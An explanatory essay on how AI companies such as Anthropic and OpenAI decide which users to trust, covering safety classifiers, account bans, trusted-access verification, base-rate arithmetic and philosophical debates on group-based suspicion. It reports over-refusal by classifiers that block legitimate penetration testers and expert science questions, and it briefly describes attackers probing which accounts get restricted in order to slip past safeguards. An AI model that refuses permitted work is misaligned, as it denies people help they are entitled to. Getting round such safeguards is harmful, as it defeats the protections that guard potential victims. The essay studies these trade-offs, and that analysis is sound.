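# Individual and group trust in how AI systems treat users

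## At what levels does an AI system decide whom to trust?

Companies that offer AI models to the public do not treat all users alike. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, refuse some requests, pass others to a weaker model, ask some customers for a passport, and close accounts, millions of them in Anthropic's case. Much of this depends on trust, meaning the company's guess about whether a person will use the model to hurt somebody.

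An AI company can base its guess about whether to trust a user on individual evidence, which is what that user has done, said or proved about themselves, such as a threat typed into the chat, a year of unremarkable use or a checked identity document. Or it can apply a group rule, which treats everyone in a category alike, whatever the company knows about each member. "Nobody under 18" is a group rule, and so is "nobody who asks for working ransomware". When should a company judge a user by individual evidence, and when may it apply a group rule? Who is harmed by each method's mistakes, the harmless users it turns away or the victims of the dangerous users it lets through?

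A false positive is a harmless request or innocent user that a safeguard flags as dangerous. The number of false positives depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of a population that has a given trait, in this case the intent to cause harm. If 2 in every 1,000 people who send a particular message mean harm, the base rate is 0.2%, and a company that refuses all 1,000 turns away 998 innocent people to stop two. A proxy is a feature that stands in for group membership without naming the group, as a postcode can stand in for ethnicity.

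### One request, five decisions

A user might paste in the code of a program that handles file uploads and ask the model whether it has a security flaw, and whether the model can write an exploit, a demonstration that an attacker could use the flaw. The user may maintain the program, or may be a penetration tester, whom a client pays to break into its systems and report the flaws. The user may also be planning to break into someone else's server. This is a dual-use request, meaning that it can serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and nothing in the code shows which one the user has.

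Several safeguards together determine whom an AI system trusts. OpenAI described its verified access for cybersecurity work as an addition to two other layers: training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and automated monitors that look for suspicious activity. This layering is common in the industry. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed twenty controls that act while a model is in use and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had features for tracing accounts, filtering outputs, controlling access by customer and restricting service by jurisdiction. The decisions are easiest to follow from the single reply outwards, though they don't always happen in that order. A country rule can apply at sign-up, and a filter can stop a request before the model responds.

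When the model replies, it can draw on the conversation, any instructions from the business that built the product and, in some products, a memory of earlier chats. It cannot check who is typing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the assistant rarely knows the user's full situation or intent, or what safeguards exist outside the model. The model can answer, answer in part, or refuse. The Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave (OpenAI, 2025), starts from an assumption of good intent and then limits the detail. Where information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts and leave out step-by-step instructions. In one worked example, a shopkeeper asks about popular shoplifting methods and gets a list of them, without directions for carrying them out. A reply about the upload program could likewise name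 the flaw and explain the repair while leaving out the exploit. OpenAI accepts that some people will misuse this kind of advice, and relies on action against their accounts to deal with it.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to look for the best response to all of them, because its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one sender in a million could use them to harm others. Other tasks are fine even if most senders mean harm, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to the rest is large. A refusal that a user takes personally is therefore largely a rule for everyone who might send that message. Claude can also judge an individual user by what they write. It should explain how to whittle a knife, but refuse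 a user who says they want to whittle one to kill their sister. It may then stay wary for the rest of that conversation, even if the user claims to have been joking.

Around the model sit safety classifiers, separate models that score requests, replies or accounts for risk. Anthropic describes its own as smaller automated systems that detect when a user asks for a task in a guarded field or when the main model produces something harmful. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained them to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories:

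- prohibited use, such as ransomware;
- high-risk dual use, which includes penetration testing, writing exploits, and finding flaws that other widely available models could not find;
- low-risk dual use, which includes finding flaws that other tools would find too;
- benign use, such as repairing a flaw that somebody has already identified.

The conversation about the upload program therefore changes category as it goes on. Searching for the flaw is low-risk or high-risk, depending on how well hidden the flaw is. The exploit is high-risk, and the patch is benign.

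Anthropic expected to block the high-risk category until it had better ways to limit access to people it knew to be trustworthy. It also blocked a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones as what it calls a safety margin, which lets a request through only if it looks very clearly safe. A wider margin catches more attacks but produces more false positives, and the company set it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The high-risk block also turns away innocent people, whom the classifier's error statistics could miss. Anthropic says legitimate work of this kind differs from the harmful sort in who is doing it and under what authorisation, and the classifier cannot establish either by scoring a piece of text. When it stops a penetration tester who has a signed contract, it has classified the request correctly, but the company has still treated an innocent person as a danger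 because it applies one rule to everyone who asks.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the Claude apps by default rerun a blocked cybersecurity request on a less capable model, Opus 4.8, and label the answer with that model's name. Users did not always have that assurance. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported the company's promise of notices in June. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so a web page the user didn't write can trigger the switch, even though it is not evidence about the user. Anthropic does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked before any output, but it does charge for blocked biology requests. It reports some of its lowest false-positive rates in biology, which implies a higher rate in cybersecurity.

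An AI company learns little about a user from one question about one security flaw. It learns more from fifty such questions about fifty unrelated firms' servers in a single night, a pattern it can see only by looking at the account. OpenAI monitors traffic to the models it rates as high or critical for cybersecurity. Its *Cybersecurity checks* explains that the company may temporarily revoke access once suspicious activity passes a set threshold. If a business that builds on these models attaches a separate identifier to each end user, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access, including colleagues and customers who did nothing suspicious. OpenAI applies the group rule here because it lacks evidence about individuals, which the business could provide by keeping better records.

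Even a long record of activity leaves a user's intent unclear. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic cut off a group of researchers over a suspicious pattern of activity, without knowing whether they were trying to make a weapon. Anthropic reported 690,000 account bans for January to June 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million for the next six months (Anthropic, 2026) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). These totals are not a count of dangerous users, because Anthropic now gives a single number that covers misuse and breaches of the terms of service and the policy on supported regions. The 2025 page mentions only the usage policy, so part of the rise may come from a broader count.

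A penetration tester whose requests the classifier keeps blocking can offer proof of identity and profession. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, recounts how Claude's coding tool blocked a request and returned an error message with a link to Anthropic's verification scheme. Approval for dual-use work came a few days after registration. In such programmes, known as trusted access, verified users get capabilities or looser safeguards that the public does not. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, and OpenAI's similar scheme, Daybreak, has two. Verification gives the company evidence that a chat does not contain, such as a government photo ID, a business registration or a record of security certifications, and the company then allows exploit requests from users in the right tier. Some limits apply to everyone; Anthropic,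 for instance, rules out extortion and any request with stated malicious intent. The programmes rely on individual proof but also apply group rules. Both companies reserve the tier meant for writing exploits for organisations, so a freelance researcher with an excellent record cannot apply for it alone.

An identity check also reveals facts unrelated to conduct, since a passport gives a date of birth and citizenship as well as a name. Ordinary users may have to show one too. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the purpose is to make sure that users are eligible for the service, and allows no exceptions. Once eligibility is the issue, the company serves the customer or closes the account based on where the customer is or who owns the customer's firm, and the question about the upload program no longer matters. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists repeated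 policy violations, sign-up from an unsupported location and being under 18 together as reasons for a ban after verification.

Citizenship may also matter. In October 2026, users complained that they had lost their Claude accounts after verifying their identity with Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). One of them was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the cause.

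### Four meanings of "group"

"Group" has meant something different at almost all of these points, and people can easily defend a rule about one kind of group and then apply that defence to another.

The people who might send the same message are a group only in the model's thought experiment. They have nothing in common except the request, and since the model cannot tell them apart, it has to give them all the same reply. That is a good argument for refusing working ransomware to everyone who asks for it. It does not justify refusing to help young men with a home network on the grounds that young men commit more computer crime, because young men as a group have not asked for anything dangerous.

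Similarities between accounts can be evidence that one operator runs them all. Suppose that 200 accounts open within an hour, pay with the same card and send the same probing questions. These similarities are evidence of a single operator, and a company that closes all 200 is acting on what each account did. If 200 strangers each ask once about a flaw reported in that morning's news, their messages are also the same, but the news explains the similarity, so it is not a sign of a single operator.

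People belong to social groups, such as an ethnicity or an age group, regardless of what they have done. Many people think it is wrong in itself to give someone worse service because of their ethnicity, whatever the group averages are. That objection doesn't apply to refusing ransomware to everyone who asks, because the refusal singles out no ethnic group. It could apply if a classifier flagged the same harmless question more often when the user wrote it in a particular dialect, since dialect can be a proxy for ethnicity.

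The argument for treating people differently by legal category, such as citizenship, may not concern danger. A sanctions law can require a company to refuse a customer it believes is harmless. If such a law named Russian citizens, language would be a poor proxy for citizenship, because the law would justify closing a Russian citizen's account but not the account of a Latvian citizen who writes to the model in Russian.

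### Suspicion and protection

The upload program addresses the suspicion that a user will harm others. Companies also restrict answers to protect the user. For example, Claude by default withholds dietary advice beyond the usual safety limits, but Anthropic lets a business switch it on, for instance if the business has confirmed medical supervision. Anthropic also wants Claude to be more careful in consumer apps, where users are more likely to be vulnerable, and less frank about risky activities if there is any sign that the user is a minor. OpenAI likewise has a separate layer of safeguards for users under 18.

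Restricting users to protect them requires a different justification from restricting them out of suspicion. Adults can accept risks to themselves, and Anthropic considers that consent when weighing possible harms, but they cannot consent for someone whose server they might take down. An adult mistaken for a fifteen-year-old is denied an answer and perhaps loses some dignity, while a penetration tester mistaken for a criminal faces something close to an accusation. Age rules are also easier to defend as protection because they need not imply that teenagers are dangerous, and every teenager eventually outgrows them. Still, both kinds of restriction can affect the user in the same way. Anthropic does not allow under-18s to use Claude, so a fifteen-year-old who asks about the upload program can lose their account because of their age, even if the program is a school project.

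## How much should group membership count when misuse is rare?

A company that knows little about a user may rely on what it knows about similar people. Suppose that members of some group misuse AI models ten times as often as everyone else. In a sense, each member then deserves ten times the suspicion, but when misuse is rare, the chance that any one of them is misusing the model is usually still very small. What the company should do about it depends on how much harm a mistake would cause, how many checks it has the resources to carry out, and how people respond to those checks.

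### From a flag to a probability

In a hypothetical population of 10 million users, one in 100,000 is malicious, and a safety classifier flags 95% of malicious users and 0.5% of innocent ones. It therefore flags 95 of the 100 malicious users and about 50,000 of the 9,999,900 innocent ones. Only about 0.2% of the users it flags are malicious, even though the classifier seems excellent.

The same sum is easier to reuse with odds, meaning the number of malicious users for each innocent one. Let there be M malicious and I innocent users, and let the classifier flag a share *a* of the first and a share *b* of the second. Then it flags *a* × M malicious users and *b* × I innocent ones, and the odds among flagged users are

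(*a* × M) / (*b* × I) = (M / I) × (*a* / *b*).

This is Bayes' rule in odds form. The first factor on the right is the odds before the flag. The second, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more often a signal appears among malicious users than among innocent ones. Here it is 95% divided by 0.5%, or 190. The odds start at 1 to 99,999 and end at 190 to 99,999, or about 1 to 526.

In a group with ten times the base rate, the odds start at 1 to 9,999 and end at 190 to 9,999, a probability of about 1.9%. Group membership multiplies the odds by ten, but about 98% of the group's flagged members are still innocent.

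A company would also struggle to establish that members of the group are ten times as likely to be malicious. In this example, the classifier flags 0.501% of ordinary users and 0.509% of the group, a difference of less than a hundredth of a percentage point. If it wrongly flagged 0.51% of the group's harmless messages instead of 0.5%, that would produce about the same gap even if the group were no more malicious than other users. A company therefore learns almost nothing about which groups are dangerous by counting flags. It needs confirmed cases, and it has few of them when misuse is rare.

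### How good are real signals?

The assumed likelihood ratio of 190 may be too high. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening AI-designed genetic sequences, reports how often three Claude models refused toxin sequences and benign ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins and 6.6% of the benign sequences, a ratio of 11.5. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% and 38%, a ratio of 2.2, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused no toxins at all. If one user in 100,000 is malicious, a signal with a ratio of 11.5 raises the chance that a flagged user is malicious to only about one in 8,700. Even this overstates how well the signal indicates intent, because the ratio compares toxins with harmless sequences, and many people who work with toxins are toxicologists.

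The assumed false-positive rate of 0.5% looks high compared with a recent figure for a working system. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that guard Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On real traffic in December 2025, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries, against 0.38% for an earlier version. That figure includes any correct refusals, so the false-positive rate can hardly be higher than 0.05%. At that rate, with the same 95% detection rate, the likelihood ratio would be 1,900, and the chance that a flagged user is malicious would rise from 0.2% to 1.9%. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold raises that chance as much as knowing that a user belongs to a group with ten times the base rate, and it does so by flagging fewer innocent people.

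However, the 0.05% rate is per query, while the example counted users. If errors occurred at random, about 0.5% of users who sent ten queries would trigger at least one false alarm.

The errors are also more common on advanced science questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the earlier system, found a false-positive rate of 1.5% on chemistry questions from a general knowledge test and 26% on chemistry questions from a much harder, graduate-level test. The newer safeguards show a similar pattern. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing firm Vals AI counted safeguard refusals as failures, Claude Fable 5's overall score barely changed, but its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%.

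This changes what a flag means. If a classifier wrongly flags 26% of an expert chemist's questions and catches 95% of dangerous ones, its likelihood ratio for expert chemistry is below 4. A company that learns that a flagged user is a chemist should therefore take the flag less seriously than it would for somebody else. Group membership can be a reason for more trust as well as less. (Whether it is fair for one profession to suffer more false alarms than another is a separate matter.)

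### Adding a second signal

If one signal is weak, a system can collect another. Suppose the second signal also has a likelihood ratio of 190 and errs independently of the first. It multiplies the odds by 190 again, raising the chance that a user with both flags is malicious to about 27%, or 78% in the group with ten times the base rate. With evidence this strong, group membership changes the assessment of the user from probably innocent to probably malicious.

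The two classifiers are independent if, among innocent users, those flagged by the first are no more likely than the rest to be flagged by the second, and the same is true among malicious users. This condition often fails. Two classifiers that learned from the same examples may both react to the word "exploit" and so wrongly flag the same penetration tester. If the second classifier flags half of the innocent users whom the first has already flagged, and 95% of the malicious ones, its likelihood ratio is 1.9. The final figures are then about 0.4% and 3.5%, while a company that multiplied by 190 twice would wrongly get 27% and 78%.

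Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence of this problem and a partial remedy. They compared classifiers that read the text of an exchange with a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity. Two text classifiers' scores correlated more closely with each other than with the probe's, and combining a probe with a text classifier gave the best protection. But the researchers measured the correlations on attempted attacks, so the result is better evidence of whether two classifiers miss the same attackers than of whether they wrongly flag the same innocent people.

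Group membership is also a signal, with a likelihood ratio of ten in this example, and the same test applies before multiplying by it. Suppose the group's higher rate of misuse comes entirely from criminals who open accounts in one country with stolen payment cards. Once the company has confirmed that a user from that country paid with their own card, the country adds no information, and multiplying by ten would be a mistake. The more a company knows about an individual, the less the group is likely to add, because individual evidence often captures whatever made the group riskier.

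### What a mistake costs

A probability of 1.9% does not settle whether to refuse. Let p be the probability that the user is malicious, H the harm that a refusal would prevent if they are, and C the cost of the refusal to an innocent user. Refusing prevents p × H of harm on average and costs innocent people (1 − p) × C. Since p is tiny, 1 − p is nearly 1, and the rule is to restrict when

p × H > C.

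This example uses an invented value of $5 for C when the user has to look up the answer elsewhere. The rule gives the following results for users the classifier has flagged.

| Harm avoided if the user is malicious | Expected harm, user outside the group | Expected harm, user in the group | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.19 | $1.86 | Answer both |
| $1,000 | $1.90 | $18.65 | Refuse only the group |
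| $10,000 | $19 | $186 | Refuse both |

Group membership changes the decision only when the harm is between about $270 and $2,600. Below that range the request is safe enough to answer for anyone, and above it the request is too dangerous to answer even for a flagged user outside the group. The top of the range is about ten times the bottom because the group's base rate is ten times higher than outsiders'. If the group's base rate were only twice as high, membership would matter over a much narrower range. So a real statistical difference between groups can often be irrelevant to what a company should do.

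When the potential harm is large enough, even the classifier's result doesn't change the decision. Suppose a request concerns an engineered disease that could kill 100,000 people, and value each life at $10 million, or $1 trillion in total. Suppose also that only one malicious user in 1,000 would succeed with the model's help and fail without it. A refusal then prevents $1 billion of expected harm per malicious user. If one user in 100,000 is malicious, that is $10,000 for every person who asks, against a cost of $5. A user whom the classifier has cleared still carries about $500 of expected harm, because the classifier misses 5% of malicious users. For a cleared user from a group with a tenth of the usual base rate, the figure is $50. Under the rule, the model refuses all of these users, and nationality or profession would have to be extraordinarily strong evidence of innocence to change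 that.

Anthropic reasoned in much this way when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false positives, but accepted them because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". Blocked queries went to a weaker model, so an innocent user usually got a worse answer rather than none. In August 2026 the company retrained its classifier and cut these switches by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday health and educational questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

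An innocent user can lose more than $5, however. A vaccine researcher might lose months of work, and may also be much less likely than a stranger to be malicious. A company that can confirm who the researcher is learns that p is lower and C is higher, and either may be enough to reverse the decision. This is the argument for trusted access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the same underlying model as Fable with looser safeguards.

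The threshold rule's obvious weakness is that a large enough H can justify refusing almost anything. The result in the disease example depends on the guess that one malicious user in 1,000 would succeed only because of the model. If the true figure were one in 10 million, the expected harm would be $1 per person and the rule would favor answering. Claims about catastrophic misuse therefore need evidence about how much the model adds to what people can already do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes the judgement that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. That is a reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't provide the probability needed to calculate expected harm.

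Another objection is that innocent people deserve more than to have their interests weighed against everyone else's. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, an article on forensic evidence, reports the legal scholar E.K. Cheng's view that criminal courts should convict as many guilty people as they can while keeping the risk of a false conviction acceptably low, rather than simply maximise utility. An AI company could similarly cap the share of innocent users it bans. A cap makes more sense for bans than for single refusals, since losing an account harms a person far more than losing an answer, and it would guard against the temptation to inflate H. Suspecting a person because of their group may also be wrong in a way the arithmetic doesn't capture, even when the arithmetic is correct.

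Responses that do less harm to innocent users need less evidence to justify them. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system refused only 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* compares using the second classifier to passing a request to a manager instead of declining it. A second automated check does almost no harm to an innocent user, so C is close to zero and a fairly weak signal can justify the check.

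### How to share out the checks

Automated classifiers can read everything, but human reviewers may have time to examine only a few hundred accounts, so a company must decide which ones. In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2009), William Press showed that examining people in proportion to their risk, so that someone with nine times the risk gets nine times the scrutiny, is under certain conditions no better than choosing people at random.

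Press, a computer scientist and computational biologist, assumed that exactly one person in a population of N is malicious and that the screener knows each person's probability of being that one. The screener picks people at random, keeps no record of whom they have already checked, and always recognises the culprit when they check them. Person *j* is the culprit with probability p<sub>j</sub>, and any given check falls on them with probability q<sub>j</sub>. If *j* is the culprit, finding them takes 1/q<sub>j</sub> checks on average, so the expected number of checks overall is the sum of p<sub>j</sub>/q<sub>j</sub> over everyone.

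If the screener checks everybody equally, every q<sub>j</sub> is 1/N and the sum is N. If the screener checks people in proportion to risk, q<sub>j</sub> equals p<sub>j</sub>, so every term is 1 and the sum is again N. Checking in proportion to risk finds high-risk culprits sooner but takes longer to find the others, and the two effects cancel. The sum is smallest when q<sub>j</sub> is proportional to the square root of p<sub>j</sub>, so somebody with nine times the risk should get three times the checks.

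Suppose 100 people in a population of 1,000 belong to a group whose members are each nine times as likely as the others to be the culprit. The chance that the culprit is in the group is then one half. Finding the culprit takes 1,000 checks on average if people are checked at random. It also takes 1,000 if they are checked in proportion to their probability of being the culprit, which puts half of all checks on the group. Checking in proportion to the square root of that probability puts a quarter of checks on the group and takes 800 on average. Press, quoted in *Racial Profiling No Better than Random Screening* (Schneier, 2009), says the trouble with strong profiling is that "it keeps retesting the same innocent individuals".

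This is a good argument against heavy profiling at an airport, where screeners may not know that they searched the same passenger last week, but it is weaker for an AI company, which keeps account records. If the screener in the example checks each person once, starting with the group, the search takes about 300 checks on average. If the screener ignores the group but still checks nobody twice, it takes about 500. Keeping a list alone therefore saves more effort than making the best use of group membership without a list.

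A list is less useful if a reviewer can check a malicious user and fail to recognise them, which is common when the evidence is a few ambiguous chats. Press also considered this case, in which even the best strategy must check the same people more than once, and the square-root rule comes closer to that strategy. The rule also shifts checks towards people whose guilt is harder to spot.

The square-root rule still needs accurate probabilities, which Scientific American's *Face Value* said would be hard to obtain. Press told the magazine that the rule would weaken profiling so much that people should ask again whether its benefits justified the harm to society, and he thought they did not. That conclusion is a moral judgement and does not follow from the mathematics. In the example, the best strategy is still to give members of the group three times as many checks each.

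### When people respond to the checks

In Press's model, the culprit doesn't respond to the screening, but real people can change what they do when they learn whom the authorities are watching. In *Against Prediction*, a 2007 book about policing and punishment, Bernard Harcourt argued that profiling can therefore increase total crime, even if the profile is accurate.

The argument depends on elasticity, here the percentage by which offending falls when checks rise by 1%. Suppose a platform has 90,000 users in one group, of whom 1% misuse it, and 10,000 in another, of whom 2% do. That makes 900 and 200 offenders. The company can check 10,000 accounts, and at first it checks 10% of each group and catches 110 people. It then starts to profile by moving 900 checks from the larger group to the smaller one, so checks fall by 10% in the larger group and rise by 90% in the smaller.

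If the larger group has an elasticity of 0.5 and the smaller one 0.1, offending rises by 5% in the larger group, adding 45 offenders, and falls by 9% in the smaller group, removing 18. The company now catches about 120 people instead of 110, but the total number of offenders rises from 1,100 to 1,127. Even if catching offenders always stops their misuse completely, the number who get away with it rises from 990 to about 1,007.

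The result reverses if both groups have an elasticity of 0.5. Offending in the smaller group then falls by 90, and profiling works. The break-even point in this example is an elasticity of 0.25 in the smaller group, half that of the larger, because the smaller group's members offend twice as often. The relative size of the groups doesn't matter when the number of checks is fixed, because a larger group has more people who might be tempted to offend, but the drop in checks per person is smaller. Shalizi, in a review of the book, instead attributes the effect to relative size as well as to elasticities.

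It is uncertain whether the profiled group is really less responsive. Moskos, another reviewer, finds the argument intriguing "but more as theory than as practice", since it relies on economic assumptions about how rationally people weigh crime and punishment. Harcourt himself acknowledges in *Against Prediction* that the American data on police searches contain no measures of elasticity or of comparative offending. A defender of profiling can add that the argument defeats only a crude version of it. A planner who knew the elasticities would move checks between the groups until one more check deterred as much misuse in either, and so would never make the mistake in the example. This is correct, but police forces do not know the elasticities, and AI companies do not seem any better placed.

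Harcourt also discusses a ratchet effect, in which profiling produces the figures that seem to justify more of it. After the company in the example starts to profile, the smaller group makes up 29% of the people it catches but only 16% of the offenders. If the company assumed that its list of banned accounts showed where misuse happens, it would profile harder the following year. Dividing catches by checks for each group would correct the error, but a classifier that learns from past bans will not do this unless somebody builds it in.

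Unlike the police, an AI company can use a classifier to check all traffic, so it doesn't have to check one group less in order to check another more. The classifier can also block a harmful answer even if the user wasn't deterred from asking for it. Harcourt's argument about shifting checks from one group to another therefore applies mainly to human review and other safeguards that a company has to ration.

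Prediction can also reduce the burden on minorities if it uses individual circumstances. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* found that police officers frisked more than 40% of even the lowest-risk people they stopped. If officers frisked only people with a high individual probability of carrying a weapon, they could find almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks, particularly of minorities. This estimate is based on the weapons people carried under the old policy, and a new policy might change that behavior.

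Deliberate responses to profiling are the hardest to predict. Harcourt (2006), in *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11*, points out that terrorist groups can recruit people who don't fit the profile or change their method of attack. After airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell dramatically, but bombings, assassinations and hostage-takings rose by proportionally more. Harcourt found no empirical evidence that racial profiling would or would not prevent terrorism overall, and concluded that governments had no good reason to give up protection against discrimination in order to use it.

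Shalizi connects the elasticity argument to "carnival booth", a method of defeating security screening in which attackers make harmless trial runs to learn which of them the screeners pick out, then send someone who was not picked. Opening a few accounts to see which ones a company restricts is much easier than sending people through an airport. If the company restricts accounts by country, the attacker can look for an account from another country. But a new account does not help against a restriction on requests for working ransomware, because the attacker has to disguise the request itself.

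## Is it wrong to suspect a person because of what others in their group did?

Under the threshold rule, a company may use group membership like any other signal, as long as it is accurate. Many people believe that acting on an accurate statistic can still wrong someone. Philosophers and lawyers have tested that belief for decades using a case about a rodeo.

Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, imagined an event with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and no witness can say whether one spectator, A, paid or climbed over the fence. The probability that A did not pay is therefore 0.501. A civil court finds against a defendant when the claim is more likely true than not, so the organisers should apparently win if they sue A. Cohen thought this would be manifestly unjust. If they could win against A, they could win against every other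 spectator too, and collect 1,000 admission fees while admitting that 499 people had already paid.

The difficulty remains even if A is less likely to have paid. If only 50 people had paid, the probability that A hadn't would be 95%, but the organisers would still be taking money from 50 people who owed nothing. Yet courts accept eyewitnesses who are wrong more than 5% of the time. AI companies face a similar problem with bans. In the earlier example, group membership raised the chance that a user with two independent flags was malicious from 27% to 78%. Much of the case against that user therefore came from what other people had done.

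### Evidence with a causal link to the act

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) used two cases to try to explain the unease. In the first, Mrs Smith swerves to avoid a weaving cab and breaks both legs. She could not see whether the cab was red or green, but Red Cab ran six of every ten cabs in town that night. In the second, Tice and Simonson independently fire shotguns at Summers, Tice with 95 pellets and Simonson with five. A single pellet kills Summers, and it is 95% likely to be Tice's. Thomson expected readers to feel at least as uncomfortable about convicting Tice of murder as about making Red Cab pay.

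Thomson suggested that both cases lack individualised evidence, meaning evidence that is causally connected in a suitable way to the defendant's having done it. Testimony from a witness that the cab looked red would count, because the cab's being red would explain why it looked red. Evidence that Red Cab had given its drivers a drunken party that evening would also count, because the party would help explain the weaving. So would evidence that a red cab with a drunk driver hit a parked car four blocks further on, because the driver's drunkenness would explain both accidents. Red Cab's share of the town's cabs does not help explain this accident.

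Statistics can pass this test. If an employer's workforce differs sharply in race from the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both the difference and the rejection of a particular applicant, so Thomson counted the figures as individualised evidence. At the rodeo, there were more spectators than receipts because people climbed the fence. By Thomson's test, that gap is individualised evidence that somebody climbed the fence, but it doesn't distinguish A from a neighbour who paid.

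Thomson conceded that eyewitnesses can be less reliable than numbers, and looked for the value of individualised evidence in a comparison with knowledge rather than in its accuracy. Alfred knows that Bert holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery, and concludes that Bert will lose. Even if Bert does lose, Alfred was right by luck and didn't know it beforehand, and selling a million more tickets would not change that. Somebody who had learned that the ticket seller tore up Bert's stubs before the draw would have had a guarantee that Bert would lose. A jury that convicts Tice on the pellet count is in Alfred's position, because it has a good reason for its verdict but would be right only by luck. Thomson sympathised with people who think it unjust to impose a penalty on that basis. How sure a jury must be that it has a guarantee depends on how much worse it is to punish the innocent than to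 release the guilty.

This view can lead courts to condemn more innocent people. Suppose courts condemn 100 defendants on statistics that are right 95% of the time, and another 100 on the word of witnesses who are right 80% of the time. They would condemn five innocent people in the first group and 20 in the second. It is hard to see how the extra 15 benefit from being condemned on evidence with a better causal connection to the facts.

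The philosopher David Enoch and colleagues have developed a more practical defence based on incentives. If A must pay because so many others climbed the fence, A loses the case whether or not A paid for admission, so honest spectators have no reason to pay next time. Likewise, users have no reason to behave well if a company will suspect them regardless. This seems a better reason than luck for wanting individual evidence, because it identifies something people lose when courts or companies do without it.

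The causal test sorts some signals on an AI platform quite well. A plan to attack a hospital would explain why a user asks for ransomware that works on that hospital's servers, but it would not explain the user's nationality. However, the test doesn't separate individuals from groups neatly. The drunken party is evidence against Red Cab as a company, but if a driver drank water and left early, it is evidence about that driver's colleagues. Membership of a ransomware gang is also a group trait, yet it helps explain an attack.

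### Must the accuser name an act?

Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, argued that the rodeo case is not a paradox, because courts start from a particular act and ask who did it. There were 501 unpaid entries, and if the organisers must pick one, the chance that A made it is one in 1,000. Schauer compared A to Sam, who boasts in a bar that he committed exactly one of the city's ten recent burglaries but won't say which. A court can't convict Sam of any particular burglary, even though he is surely a burglar.

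The argument works better for Sam than for A. A entered the rodeo only once, so the organisers can name A's entry as the act, and the probability that it was unpaid is again 0.501. Schauer also accepted that cases like the cab remain puzzling, because the accident is specific and only the culprit is unknown.

Schauer then asked whether courts are right to insist on a specified act. Suppose that four women independently accuse John of sexual assault and each accusation is 80% likely to be true. If conviction requires a probability above 90%, John is acquitted of all four charges. Yet the chance that all four accusations are false is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%, so it is 99.84% likely that John assaulted at least one of the women. An AI company may hold a similar record of a user, such as a dozen ambiguous chats, none of which would justify a ban alone. Combining them differs from the rodeo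 problem because every chat concerns the same person's conduct. But the calculation requires the items to be independent, as with two classifiers' flags, and a dozen misreadings of the same harmless project would not be.

### The claim to be treated as an individual

People who object to group suspicion often say that they want to be treated as individuals. The argument behind this can be set out in steps:

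1. How much suspicion a person deserves depends on what that person has done or decided.
2. What other members of the group did is not something that this person did or decided.
3. A statistic about the group is therefore not evidence about this person.
4. To restrict somebody without evidence about them is to treat them as a specimen of their group, which wrongs them.
5. So a company wrongs a user when it restricts them because of a group statistic, even an accurate one.

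Premise 2 is hard to dispute, and critics most often target premise 3. Schauer's 2003 book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* defends generalisation on the ground that nobody can make decisions about people without it. Even individual tests depend on it. An employer who replaces a retirement age with a medical examination still relies on what usually happens to people with those results. Schauer does not accept every accurate generalisation, however. For instance, people tend to give race more weight than the figures support, which is a reason to forbid its use even where it has some predictive value.

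Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a Danish political philosopher, made a similar point in a 2011 article on statistical discrimination, arguing that all evidence about a person is ultimately statistical. A threat typed into a chat counts against its author only because people who type threats commit the threatened act more often than people who don't. If group statistics are not evidence about an individual, neither is the threat, and premise 3 would leave a company with no evidence about anyone.

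Thomson had already answered a version of this. Statistics can differ in kind even if all our confidence in causes comes from statistics, including our confidence that pressing the "T" key puts a "t" on the page. A court can use statistics to judge how likely it is that a witness saw red because the cab was red, which is different from counting red cabs. The distinction holds, but Lippert-Rasmussen's argument still defeats premise 3 as stated. A group statistic is evidence about each member, though often very weak, and anyone who objects to its use has to say what is wrong with using it.

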